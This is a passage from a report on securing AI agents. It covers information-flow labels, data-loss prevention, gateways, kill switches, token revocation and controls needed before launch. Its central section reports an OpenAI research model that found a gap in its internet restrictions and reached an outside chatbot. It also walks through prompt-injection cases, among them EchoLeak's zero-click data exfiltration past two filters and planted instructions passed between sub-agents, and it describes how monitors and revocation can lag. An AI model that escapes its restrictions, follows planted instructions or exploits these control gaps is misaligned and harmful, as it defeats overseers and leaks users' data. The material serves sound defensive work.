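text    = quarantined_model("Explain the late delivery", record)
send_email(to=address, body=text)
```

The privileged model writes all four lines before anything opens the customer's file, so a note planted in the file can't add a fifth. The note could still cause the quarantined model to return an attacker's address. CaMeL therefore runs the program in its own interpreter, which records that `address` came from the customer's file. A rule can require a trusted recipient, and the system can ask Novak to approve any other recipient.

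Independent reruns show that these rules keep agents from finishing many ordinary tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) tested CaMeL on the banking tasks from AgentDojo, a common benchmark in which agents do office work while attackers plant instructions in what they read. With its rules on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished, but completed only 18 of 48 ordinary task runs, about half as many as with its rules off. *SecureClaw* (2026) adapted CaMeL to the full benchmark and found that none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own system, also called SecureClaw, completed 59. Both reruns come from researchers promoting their own systems, but the results agree closely.

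CaMeL's tracking also has gaps. Garby and colleagues describe a program that sets "rich" to yes, then changes it to no if a customer's balance is low. If the balance is high, the value never changes, so the interpreter doesn't mark it as secret. The program can then send an email only if "rich" is yes, and an outsider who receives it can infer that the balance is high. That fact alone may be harmless, but an attacker who can repeat the trick could work out the whole balance.

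### FIDES: hide data until the agent needs it

Microsoft's FIDES, which Costa and colleagues describe, lets the agent plan as it goes. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the agent's current context, FIDES stores it under a name such as `#read_emails_0` and shows the model only the name. The model can pass the stored text to another tool without reading it. If the model reads the text, its context takes on the text's label, and the rules may block later actions.

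Sometimes the agent needs only one fact from an email, such as whether it asks for a meeting. FIDES can have a quarantined model answer that question with yes or no. A malicious email might cause the wrong answer, but a yes or no can't contain a new instruction, so a company may decide that the answer is safe to act on.

Costa and colleagues also tested FIDES on AgentDojo. An ordinary agent without label checks fell for 152 attacks, and FIDES with checks fell for none after the researchers removed cases that the benchmark had misjudged. An ordinary agent with the same checks also fell for none, so the checks provide the security. FIDES's hidden variables let the agent do some of the work that the checks would otherwise block. The table gives the share of ordinary tasks completed with GPT-4o.

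| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack | 93% | 20% | 48% |

FIDES did worse on the travel tasks, where the rules blocked little and GPT-4o often mishandled the hidden variables. Its travel score rose to 68% with o1, a stronger reasoning model.

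The perfect security score calls for some caution because Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every field that the benchmark's attacks used. A company can't do the same because it doesn't know where the next attack will come from. FIDES also doesn't stop outsiders from learning something from the order of an agent's actions, and a planted instruction can still make a summary wrong.

### Why labels spread until little work gets through

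Suppose agent-07 reads a salary file for one task and keeps it in memory. The software can't determine which parts of a model's input influenced its output, so the safe assumption is that all of them did. Everything agent-07 writes from then on gets the salary file's label, so the rules block even a note about a late parcel. Researchers call this label creep. In the extreme case, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out, every piece of data has every label, and the labels no longer distinguish anything.

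Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated how much a better arrangement of agents could limit the spread of sensitive labels. They measured the share of tool calls that either introduced a sensitive label or ran under one. Passing messages through a central coordinator increased this share, because the coordinator picked up every label it handled. In a 20-call task with four sensitive calls, the share was about 5 percentage points higher than with direct links between agents.

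Linking every agent directly to every other avoids that, but 5 agents then need 10 links and 20 need 190, and somebody has to monitor each one. Giving all the sensitive tools to a few agents also helped. None of these arrangements removed the problem, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need safe ways to remove labels (declassification). Their simulation used no real models, so although it shows which designs spread labels least, it can't predict how many tasks a company would lose.

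Another approach is to estimate which inputs really affected an output. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) introduces a tracker called NeuroTaint and compares it with FIDES. In 140 test cases where no data passed from source to output, FIDES wrongly reported a flow in 94 and NeuroTaint in one. However, in 14 other cases where unrelated sources covered the same topic, NeuroTaint raised a false alarm every time, while FIDES did so in nine.

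*Sightline* (2026) removed half of the unnecessary labels from an agent running a small model, Qwen3-8B, but missed real flows in 3.9% of runs. That trade-off may be acceptable for delivery notices, but for salary data it loses the main advantage of labels, which is that they don't depend on a model's judgement.

### What the 2026 designs add

Microsoft researchers argue that the earlier comparisons were unfair to label checks. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, point out that companies rarely let an unprotected agent take consequential actions without asking a person. They therefore counted how many tasks each agent could finish with no human approval, using the model o3-mini:

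| Agent | Tasks finished without approval |
|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that asks before every consequential action | 24.3% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
| Prudentia, their new design | 59.1% |

By this measure, labels let agents do more. Prudentia gives the model the rules, so the model can take them into account when planning. It can also have a person approve a source once. If Novak confirms that an email containing ten jobs is genuine, the agent can do all ten without asking again. This works only if Novak reads the email properly. Label checks also can't replace approvals meant to catch the agent's own mistakes.

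Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori on a language whose flow-tracking rules they proved correct with a proof checker. Randori completed as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its rules off, within the margin of error, and resisted attacks in all but two of 1,296 runs. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to make whatever payment was listed in a file, and the attacker had changed the file. Labels can't help much when the user has told the agent to trust the file.

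Sub-agents need extra protection. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran three agents that each used CaMeL. One read job applications from a database, a coordinator summarised them, and a third sent the summary to a colleague. An instruction planted in the database was carried into the summary. The coordinator put the summary into its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and so also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

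Their fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately, so the third agent's planner never reads the summary. Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent and never with multi-CaMeL. Without CaMeL, 36.1% of attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 and none against the newer GPT-5.5, though Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5 might still fail against attackers who adapt to it.

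The restrictions also reduce task completion less for stronger models. On a separate set of industrial tasks, adding CaMeL to each agent lowered completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 for the two strongest models. Token use varies much more. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted both 2025 designs to agents that operate a computer screen, and reports a token overhead of 1.88 times for the CaMeL version and 29.6 times for the FIDES version, which sends the planner the full history at every step.

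### Simpler limits, and how EchoLeak got out

A company can limit leaks without tracking every label by restricting where data can go. Agent-07's mail tool could accept a customer number instead of an address, and the gateway would look up the address, so a planted note could not replace it with another one. The gateway can also allow web requests only to approved sites. The content still needs its own check, because the agent could send the wrong information to the right customer.

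The EchoLeak attack shows why it matters where an agent can send data. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs reported to Microsoft that a single email could make its office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, give away company data. In this kind of attack, instructions hidden in the email cause the assistant to find private data and put it into the address of a web link (Willison, 2025). Any request to that address sends the data to the attacker's server. EchoLeak was "zero-click", meaning the employee didn't have to do anything.

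Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* identifies two controls that failed. Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions didn't catch the email, and the filter that should have removed outside links missed the one used in the attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Microsoft finished its fix in May and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June. EchoLeak is evidence that data could leak by this route, but Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw in real attacks, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. A strict list of permitted destinations might have closed the route even after the classifier failed, provided that nothing on the list could forward data elsewhere.

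**Retrieval under the user's permissions** applies the access limits of a delegated credential to searches. The search tool should remove any document that Novak is not allowed to open before the results reach the model. Instructing the model not to reveal such documents is much weaker protection. If Novak asks in a team chat, the search should return only what everyone in the chat is allowed to read. These limits would not have stopped EchoLeak, which targeted data that the victim was allowed to see.

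Redacting a record before the model reads it can be as simple as leaving out a column, such as the card number, which agent-07 doesn't need to explain a late delivery. If a task does need the number, the tool can give the model a placeholder such as `[card-1]`, and the gateway can insert the real number when it calls the payment system. Redacting free text is less reliable because the software has to find the number first, and a number spelled out in words won't match the patterns it searches for.

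### The Copilot fault: a correct label that the software ignored

In early 2026, companies' Microsoft DLP rules failed to stop Copilot Chat from using emails labelled confidential. Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails Despite DLP Safeguards* reports that a code error let Copilot summarise these emails if they were in a user's Sent Items or Drafts folder. Microsoft's notice said that Copilot was "incorrectly" processing them.

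Underhill (2026), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls*, dates the bug's discovery to 21 January. By 10 February, Microsoft was rolling out a fix. The software hadn't applied the DLP rule to two folders. Recognition and labelling had both worked, and no attacker was involved. The emails were in users' own mailboxes, so checking users' permissions wouldn't have helped.

Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes an administrator who learned of the error only from a reader's comment. By the time the administrator asked Copilot about "Project Bunny", a fictitious project mentioned in a labelled email, the fix had arrived. Copilot replied that it had found a reference but couldn't disclose the content. Even that reply reveals that a confidential email about the project exists, which could matter if the project were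 a merger. A company can run the same test before go-live by putting a labelled dummy email in every folder the agent can search.

### Extend DLP or restrict access first?

Some security teams want to extend their existing DLP to agents because the company has already labelled its files, written its rules and trained staff to handle alerts. The same rules can cover employees and agents, and they catch common accidents such as a whole card number in an email. Restricting access can make an agent useless, because agent-07 can't write about a delivery without reading the delivery record. DLP is available now, while CaMeL and FIDES have been shown to work mainly on benchmarks, where they stopped agents from completing many ordinary tasks. The Copilot rule worked as intended after the fix.

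Ideas from flow tracking can also improve DLP. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) proposes a checker that receives the outgoing text together with every record that may have contributed to it. By comparing them, the checker can catch a paraphrase that a filter reading only the outgoing text would miss. It returns only "safe" or "blocked", because an explanation could reveal what a record contains. The checker still relies on judging text, so it can be wrong.

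The case for restricting access first is that an agent can't leak data it never had, however it rewrites its output. Willison argues that a filter that stops 99% of attacks fails as security, because attackers will look for the other 1%. The EchoLeak attack got past two filters. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends adding flow labels on top of least-privilege access, which means giving an agent only the access its task needs. Most respondents in Baron's survey said that agents often have more access than they need, so many companies could remove some without losing useful work.

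The argument for restricting access first is stronger, mainly because it makes every later control easier. If agent-07 can read only delivery records and write only to the customer concerned, a DLP filter has far fewer ways to fail. But access limits can't determine what belongs in a particular email. The internal notes about customer 4471 might be in the same record as the delivery date, and agent-07 might need both to write a sensible reply. DLP or a flow label then has to keep the notes out of the email, and for the most sensitive data, the company can hold the email until a person approves it.

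## Automated responses: holding, restricting and stopping an agent

A gateway can refuse a tool call before it runs, so a forbidden email never reaches the mail server. Most other responses take effect after the agent has acted and can only limit what it does next. A company needs both kinds, because refusing one call leaves the agent free to try another, as agent-07 did with its reworded email.

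### From an alert to a restoration

The table lists possible responses to agent-07, roughly from mildest to most severe. Restoring comes last because it repairs damage that the others failed to prevent.

| Response | What it stops | What it leaves running | Can the company undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | Nothing | Everything | There is nothing to undo |
| Hold for approval | One call or session, until someone decides | The agent's other sessions | Yes, though the email may go out late |
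| Reduce permissions | One kind of action, such as sending email | The agent, with its remaining tools | Yes |
| Revoke credentials | Calls to systems that notice the revocation | The agent's software, and access to systems that still accept the old token | Yes, with new credentials, but tasks may have failed meanwhile |
| Isolate | Contact with other machines | The software on its own machine, with its memory intact | Yes, by reconnecting it |
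| Halt | The agent's software | Sub-agents and scheduled jobs elsewhere | Partly, as a restart loses unsaved work |
| Restore | The lasting effects of some changes | Copies of data that have already left | Only if the company saved the state it replaced |

A company doesn't have to try these responses in order. If an agent is deleting customer records, it makes sense to halt it first and investigate afterwards. In less urgent cases, isolating the agent is often better than halting it, because a halt can erase the working memory that an investigator needs.

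OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that tracks everything an agent has done so far in a session, and can pause the session and alert the user. If the alarm was false, the user lets the agent continue. OpenAI built the monitor after a long-running model failed during internal use in ways that its earlier tests had missed.

Reducing permissions suits an agent that does useful work but has one ability that looks dangerous. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* describes trust scores from 0 to 1,000, which fall when an agent breaks a rule and can recover when it follows the rules. Another option is to replace a tool that makes changes with one that only proposes them. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes a design for agents that manage servers, in which an agent can propose a change and separate software applies it and keeps the earlier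 versions, so restoring the old state is routine.

Restricting tools by name alone may miss dangerous uses of them. The same design gives the example of a command that sets how many copies of a program run. Setting the number to five is ordinary maintenance, but setting it to zero shuts the program down.

Restrictions also fail if a system checks permissions only when the agent starts. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes a customer support agent that relies on saved permission decisions. An attacker who compromises one of its components can keep using sensitive account functions, because the system doesn't check permissions again for each request.

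### How Aegis checks a call before it runs

Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026), in *AEGIS*, describe the open-source gateway whose signed records came up earlier. In their example, a user asks an agent to summarise customer feedback. An instruction planted in the feedback causes the model to request a database command that lists every user and then deletes the audit log. Aegis would handle the request as follows:

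1. A small program inside the agent's software intercepts the call, sends the tool's name and inputs to the gateway, and suspends the agent.
2. The gateway extracts every piece of text from the inputs, down to 32 levels of nesting. If there is too much text to extract, or it lies too deep, the gateway marks the call as suspicious.
3. It compares the text with 22 patterns of known attacks. The content of the inputs counts for more than the tool's name, so a harmless-sounding name can't disguise a dangerous command.
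4. It checks the call against the company's own rules, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person.
5. If it holds the call, a reviewer sees the tool, the full inputs and the reasons for suspicion, and clicks "allow" or "block". The agent's software asks for the decision every two seconds, for up to five minutes, and the agent does nothing else in the meantime.
6. The gateway adds the decision to its signed log.

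A company has to decide what happens when the five minutes run out. Refusing the call is the safer default, because releasing it would treat a reviewer's absence as approval.

In testing, Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a set that Yuan and colleagues compiled. It also blocked 6 of 500 harmless calls, a false alarm rate of 1.2%. It added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. Users wouldn't notice this delay, because a model typically takes one to thirty seconds to respond. The test ran on a local installation, and a gateway in another data centre would add network time.

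Aegis's perfect score is much weaker evidence than the delay. The 48 attacks weren't a random sample of what a company will face, because Yuan and colleagues drew them from documented techniques, which are what Aegis checks for. Even if the sample had been random, the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 7%. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that Aegis may miss new variants. An email that discloses too much in ordinary English might match none of the 22 patterns. Aegis also can't stop a call that bypasses the program inside the agent's software.

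At 100,000 harmless calls a day, a 1.2% false alarm rate would stop 1,200 of them. Because that rate is based on only six errors, anything from about 440 to 2,600 is plausible. All six errors were legitimate database queries containing "or", a word that also appears in a common attack. A company whose agents write many such queries could therefore see far more than 1,200 false alarms a day, while one whose agents only send email might see almost none.

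*Parallax* (2026) shows what catching the last few attacks can cost. It tested another gateway with two settings:

| Gateway | Attacks blocked | Harmless calls stopped in the test | At 100,000 harmless calls a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 48 of 48 | 6 of 500 | 1,200 |
| Parallax, default | 277 of 280 | 0 of 50 | 0, but as many as 7,100 would be plausible |
| Parallax, strictest | 280 of 280 | 18 of 50 | 36,000 |

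The strictest setting would catch three more attacks in 280 but would also stop over a third of ordinary work. One of the three attacks deleted a temporary file, and another sent data to a web address that looked like a legitimate checking service. A company would do better to keep the default setting and restrict where the agent may send data.

False alarm rates for single calls and for whole runs aren't comparable. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review, reports that a system called Agent-Sentry stopped 94.3% of injections that would have succeeded and interrupted 4.9% of harmless runs. Aegis's false alarm rate of 1.2% is per call. If a run has 20 calls and the errors are independent, that rate would interrupt about 21% of harmless runs.

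### How far an agent gets before it stops

The number of calls an agent can make before a response takes effect is its speed multiplied by the time to detect the problem and the time to stop the agent:

calls = rate × (detection time + stopping time)

An agent that makes two calls a second makes 2 × 65 = 130 calls if detecting a problem takes 30 seconds and stopping the agent takes 35. The table shows stopping time separately because it varies far more between methods than detection time does. In every row, the agent has made 60 calls before the alert.

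| How long the agent keeps going after the alert | Further calls |
|---|---|
| 35 seconds | 70 |
| 15 minutes | 1,800 |
| 1 hour, a common token lifetime | 7,200 |
| 2.5 hours | 18,000 |

Slowing the agent down is often the easiest improvement. If the gateway limited agent-07 to ten calls a minute, the agent could make only about 11 in those 65 seconds. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, each agent, tool and session has its own limit, so a company could cap emails tightly without restricting database searches.

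The 35 seconds come from OpenAI's *Control Room*, a system announced in November 2026 for stopping the company's own research jobs. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that each job gets a number. Whenever a job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room whether the job with that number may continue. Once somebody stops the job, the check fails. To handle the volume of requests, the system stores the results of these checks for a short time, which causes the delay of up to 35 seconds. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

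Control Room cuts off the model, so it doesn't rely on the job to stop itself. The rest of the job may keep running, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. The article also notes that OpenAI has published no independent tests of the system and no figures on false alarms.

A company that deploys agents shouldn't treat 35 seconds as a standard to meet. OpenAI controls the machines that run its models, whereas most companies rent a model from a provider and can't add a check to the provider's machines. They can get a similar effect by having their own gateway refuse every call from a stopped task. How fast a task must be stopped depends on what the agent can do. For payments, even one of the 130 calls may be too many, and only a check before each call is fast enough.

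The 2.5 hours in the table come from an incident at OpenAI in September. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that a research model found a gap in its internet restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. The monitor quickly raised an alert and a person acknowledged it, but the alert didn't trigger the expected automatic stop, and staff were unsure whether it should have. Somebody shut the run down by hand about two and a half hours later.

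### Why a revoked token can keep working

An agent may keep its access after an administrator disables its account. Many systems check only a token's signature and expiry time, without contacting the login service on each request, so an existing token can still work until it expires.

Login services limit the damage by issuing two kinds of token. According to Microsoft Tech Community, Microsoft's access tokens last 60 to 90 minutes and give access to the mail server or another system. Its refresh tokens last 14 days or more and can be used only to get new access tokens. If the company revokes agent-07's refresh token at 14:05, the agent can't get another access token, but one issued at 14:04 may work until after 15:00. Microsoft says Azure DevOps, its service for software teams, may take up to an hour to detect that an administrator has deleted a user's account.

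Shorter token lifetimes would narrow this gap, but Microsoft tried them and found that they made its services less reliable without removing the risk. The lifetime of a few minutes recommended earlier for delegated credentials is more practical for an agent, because it can exchange tokens without interrupting a user, though the login service then has to handle many more requests.

The alternative is continuous access evaluation, in which the login service notifies other systems when something important changes. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* describes what happens when an administrator revokes a user's access. The login service notifies Exchange, Microsoft's mail service. The next time the user's software presents its token, Exchange rejects it, even though it hasn't expired, and requires a new one. The login service won't issue one until the user signs in again. Microsoft aims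 for this to happen almost at once, but warns that it can take up to 15 minutes.

These tokens can last up to 28 hours because the notices replace frequent expiry. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) argues that this is reasonable only if every application acts on the notices, and some don't. An agent making two calls a second could make 201,600 calls in 28 hours.

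The notices cover events such as a disabled account, a changed password or an administrator revoking a user's tokens. These events concern user accounts, so a company shouldn't assume that the notices protect it from an agent with its own identity. Reducing permissions can also take longer than revoking access. If an administrator removes an account from a group that can read customer files, for example, Microsoft says the change can take up to a day to reach every service. It recommends revoking the user's sessions when the change is urgent.

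There are few measurements of how quickly revocation takes effect. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) describes a test in which Fabian Bader timed revocation in 15 scenarios. Disabling or deleting an account also invalidated some ordinary tokens, which is better than the general description suggests. Some changes to a user's login methods triggered no notice. Bader ran each scenario only once, so a company should time its own systems by revoking a test agent's access while the agent makes harmless calls.

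### Stopping the right agent

If agent-07 works under Novak's account, disabling the account also locks Novak out. Microsoft says that a re-enabled account typically takes 15 minutes to work again in Teams and SharePoint, and 35 to 40 minutes in Exchange. A single false alarm could therefore leave Novak without email for well over half an hour, which gives the security team a reason to hesitate when an alarm is real.

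Giving agent-07 its own identity avoids this, but if forty employees share the agent, stopping it over one suspicious task interrupts all of them. With a delegation identifier, the gateway can refuse calls from Novak's task and let the other thirty-nine employees continue.

Sub-agents cause the opposite problem, where the company stops too little. Suppose agent-07 has asked agent-12, which holds its own token, to send a batch of emails. Halting agent-07 doesn't affect that token, so the emails keep going out. The company has to find everything agent-07 started, but Nian and colleagues note that runtime systems such as Aegis often record which agent made a call more reliably than the chain of agents that led to it.

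The gateway can use the parent links described earlier to stop a task and all its descendants together. It should first prevent the task from starting new sub-agents or obtaining new tokens, then revoke the existing ones. Otherwise, the agent may create replacements during the cleanup. Control Room similarly stops every model working under the same job number. Neither method stops scripts the agent has scheduled to run later or emails already in the mail server's queue, so somebody has to look for those separately.

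### Should software or a person decide?

The main argument for stopping an agent automatically is speed. The agent in the timing example makes 240 calls in two minutes, and few reviewers could read an alert, find the trace and reach a decision in that time. *Humans Can't Keep Up With AI Agents And Shouldn't Try* (Witts, 2026) quotes a Google Cloud executive who calls human involvement "just too slow" against attacks by agents. Google sells automated security products, but the timing example supports the executive's point.

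Stopping an agent automatically can also do harm, even when the alarm is correct. If an agent changes a customer's order by cancelling it and placing a new one, a halt between the two steps leaves the customer with no order. Restarting the agent may make things worse, for instance if it repeats a refund because it has no record that the first one succeeded. To reduce these problems, a company can let the agent finish the current transaction before it stops, unless the transaction is itself the danger. It can also give each refund a unique number, so that the payment system ignores a repeat.

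Attackers may also trigger shutdowns on purpose. Aegis can revoke an agent's access after repeated violations. If a customer sends three messages with planted instructions and agent-07 tries to follow them, the gateway will block all three attempts and may then suspend the agent for everybody, which would shut down customer support even though the attacker obtained no data. Limiting the automatic response to that customer's task would keep the rest of the service running. If violations then appear across many tasks, a person can decide whether to stop the whole agent.

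Asking a person to approve every doubtful call risks approval fatigue, the habit of clicking "allow" without thinking, which NIST warns about. A reviewer who spent one minute on each of the 1,200 false alarms from earlier would need 20 hours a day. At the rate assumed for monitoring, ten harmful calls in a million, only about one request in 1,200 would be dangerous, and few people would still be reading carefully when it arrived.

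ASIS International's *The Authority Gap* makes the related argument that analysts rely too much on automated suggestions, and recommends that people oversee the rules instead of individual actions. The article gives an opinion but does not measure how quickly approvals become careless. A company can measure this by adding a few obviously bad test requests to the queue and counting how many are approved.

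Asking people for approval less often is probably the best remedy. *Aegis OS* (2026), an unrelated system with a similar name, confines coding agents so that most of their actions need no approval. In five sessions of their own, its developers recorded 15 approvals in 2,040 tool calls, or about one in 136. At 100,000 calls a day, that rate would still produce about 735 requests. A company can reduce requests further by fixing whichever rule causes the most false alarms, or by having people approve email templates instead of individual emails.

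On balance, software should make the quick decisions that a person can easily reverse, such as holding an email or suspending one task. It should stop an agent completely only in response to a few clear signs, such as mass deletion. A person should decide when the agent may start again, because by then speed matters less and someone needs to understand what went wrong.

### When the controls themselves fail

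A system fails closed if it refuses requests when one of its controls stops working, and fails open if it lets them through. Control Room fails closed, so research jobs get no model output if it goes down. Aegis applies the same principle on a smaller scale by treating inputs it can't fully read as suspicious.

If the gateway fails closed, every fault in it interrupts the company's work. A gateway that is available 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If it fails closed, the agents do nothing during those minutes. If it fails open, one agent making two calls a second makes about 5,200 unchecked calls. Accidents would rarely coincide with those minutes, but an attacker who knows that the gateway fails open can overload it and then act.

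Storing recent permissions lets agents continue through a short fault, but it also delays stops, as with Control Room's 35-second delay. If a company stores permissions for ten minutes, an agent may continue for ten minutes after the company stops it.

The right choice depends on what the agent was about to do and which control is missing:

| What has failed | Reading a delivery record | Sending an email or a payment |
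|---|---|---|
| The check before each call | Continue only if the database still enforces its own limits | Refuse |
| The audit log | Continue while a protected local copy has space | Continue only if the local copy works, otherwise refuse |
| The monitor | Continue, and review the records later | Hold for approval or refuse |
| The approval tool | Continue, as no approval is needed | Refuse whatever needs approval |

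Although logging runs in the background, it deserves strict treatment because repairing the log later doesn't restore missing entries. A short local backup solves most of this problem if the agent can't edit it.

Stopping some agents, such as one that sends safety warnings, may do more harm than letting them continue. A fixed program can take over by sending a standard warning to a set list of recipients. It doesn't need the checks that an agent does, because it doesn't choose its own words or recipients.

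## What should be in place before an agent goes live

A company could switch on agent-07 today and later add logging, monitoring, data loss prevention and a way to stop the agent. Or it could set a gate, so that the agent gets no access to real data or systems until someone has shown that these controls work. A gate delays useful work, so the company needs a good reason for it.

### Why the controls should come first

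Logging should start before go-live partly because, as Nian and colleagues point out, investigators who start after an incident can combine surviving records but can't recreate evidence that nobody captured. If agent-07 sent an email in March and the company began recording approvals in April, the log won't show whether a person approved it.

However, other records can fill some gaps. The mail server may still hold the email's text, and Lee may have kept a message about approving it. The evidence argument is strongest for facts that only one system can record, such as approvals. It supports having logging ready on the first day, but it doesn't show that DLP or a way to stop the agent must be ready then too.

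One argument for those controls is that tests don't reveal everything an agent will do in use. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies warn that evaluation methods can be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reflect real conditions. They conclude that this makes reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible". OpenAI's long-running model, for example, failed during internal use in ways that earlier tests had missed.

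A company can check fairly reliably whether its gateway refuses an email to a forbidden address, so the agencies' conclusion is too strong for the controls around an agent. But if tests can't predict how the agent itself will behave, passing the pre-launch checks can't prove that it is safe. Passing can only show that the company would probably notice certain kinds of trouble and be able to respond.

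Speed is the other reason for a gate. An agent that makes two calls a second makes 172,800 calls in the day an engineer might need to add a missing filter. The company could switch the agent off much sooner if it has a working way to do so. Speed is therefore a good reason to require a stop mechanism and a check on irreversible actions before go-live, but a weaker reason to require the other controls.

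Many agents also work slowly. If agent-07 drafts five emails a day for Novak, people have plenty of time to add controls, provided somebody is monitoring it. The false police tip consisted of a single form, and Anthropic took 72 days to discover it.

These arguments strongly support having logging, basic monitoring, a stop mechanism and checks on irreversible actions in place before go-live. Fine-tuning the monitoring can wait until afterwards, because the company needs real activity to learn what is normal for the agent.

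### Three objections, and release in stages

A company can decide what an agent's log must contain before the agent goes live, because it already knows its own rules and can work out the required fields from them. It can also start by recording more than it expects to need and cut back later, but it can't add details to old entries. Some engineers object that a company learns which controls it needs only by using the agent. They are partly right, since nobody can set a sensible alert threshold for agent-07 before seeing how many records an ordinary task needs.

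Another objection is that existing controls are enough for a low-risk agent. The government guidance partly supports this, since it treats AI systems as IT systems and recommends managing their risks within existing security frameworks. If an agent only answers questions about the staff handbook, the document system's access rules and an ordinary log may well be enough.

Deciding which agents are low-risk is difficult. The guidance describes a purchasing agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. The organisation reviews the agent's permissions only at the start, and other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool connected to the agent and uses the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments without triggering an alert. A company should therefore judge an agent's risk by everything it can reach, including through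 its tools and sub-agents.

The most practical objection is that delay pushes staff towards unapproved tools. If Novak has to wait three months for agent-07, they may paste customer records into a personal chatbot account, where the company has no logs, no DLP and no way to intervene. Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops reported that some employees already use personal accounts, though the workshops didn't establish how many do so because an approved tool was late. The risk is plausible enough that a company should count delay as a drawback of its go-live requirements.

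Releasing the agent in stages largely answers all three objections. The guidance recommends phased deployment, in which an agent's access and independence grow step by step, and continuous evaluation to decide when to expand or reduce them. Agent-07 could start by reading delivery records and drafting emails for Novak to send. Later it could correct delivery dates in the database, then send emails that Lee has approved, and finally send routine emails by itself.

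At each stage, the company needs only the controls for the access it is about to grant. Novak gets a useful tool early, and the company learns what normal activity looks like while mistakes are still easy to correct. The first stage still counts as go-live because the agent is reading real customer data, so the log must be in place even if the company calls this stage a pilot.

An agent's success at one stage is limited evidence of how it will perform at the next. Suppose Novak accepts 200 of agent-07's drafts without changing them. This suggests that the agent writes good emails, but it is little evidence of how the agent would respond to a planted note if it could send emails itself. Novak can also catch some errors in drafts that nobody will catch once the agent sends emails itself. The next stage's controls therefore need their own tests.

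Access can also grow without anyone deciding that it should. An engineer may add a refund tool to fix an urgent problem and never remove it. The company can prevent this by giving each extra permission an expiry date and an owner who must renew it. The guidance recommends expiry timers when agents delegate work, and they also work for permissions the company itself grants an agent.

### What government bodies recommend

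*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* is guidance from six government agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Its recommendations create no legal duties. The general advice is to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data, which may be stricter than many companies expect. Read strictly, this would rule out letting agent-07 email account details to customers. But the guidance also recommends human approval for high-impact actions, so the agencies evidently expect some organisations to use agents for more than low-risk tasks.

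An appendix lists security prerequisites for organisations to meet before they introduce agents. They include:

- strong authentication and only the access that each role needs
- credentials that expire when a job is complete
- monitoring of components for unusual behaviour
- incident response plans that the organisation tests regularly

The recommendations on data loss prevention (DLP) and on keeping agents away from their logs are in the main text but not the appendix, so a company that used only the appendix as its checklist would miss both. The advice on DLP tuned to agents' behaviour is for developers and vendors, and the advice on logs is for vendors and operators.

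The guidance says agents should have "no write access to logs". Taken literally, this would leave some evidence unrecorded, because only the agent's own software can record that the model refused a request. A practical reading is that the software may send new entries to a separate collector but can't change or delete anything there. The guidance also recommends holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed and approved it.

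The Australian Government's technical standard for AI has an addendum on agents, written for government agencies. The addendum says agencies "must" test and monitor their agents, but it also calls itself best-practice guidance. A private company can use it as a model but does not have to follow it.

Testing under the addendum includes checking whether people can trace an agent's decisions and whether the agent stays within its access controls. The Australian Government also suggests adversarial tests that cover data leakage. The addendum recommends kill switches, a way to restore the last safe state, and secure removal of agents that are no longer in use. It also calls for "auditable reasoning logs" that people can review. Agencies that follow this advice still need to record tool calls and approvals.

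Most companies buy at least part of their agents' software, so they have to divide this work with a vendor. The vendor has to build logging that captures each tool call, its inputs and its result, because the company can't turn on logging that the software doesn't have. The company has to configure the logging for its own use, protect the logs and decide which events raise alerts. When agents from several vendors work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them is in the best position to link their records. The contract should state these responsibilities and how quickly the vendor must hand over logs after an incident.

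### What the EU AI Act will require

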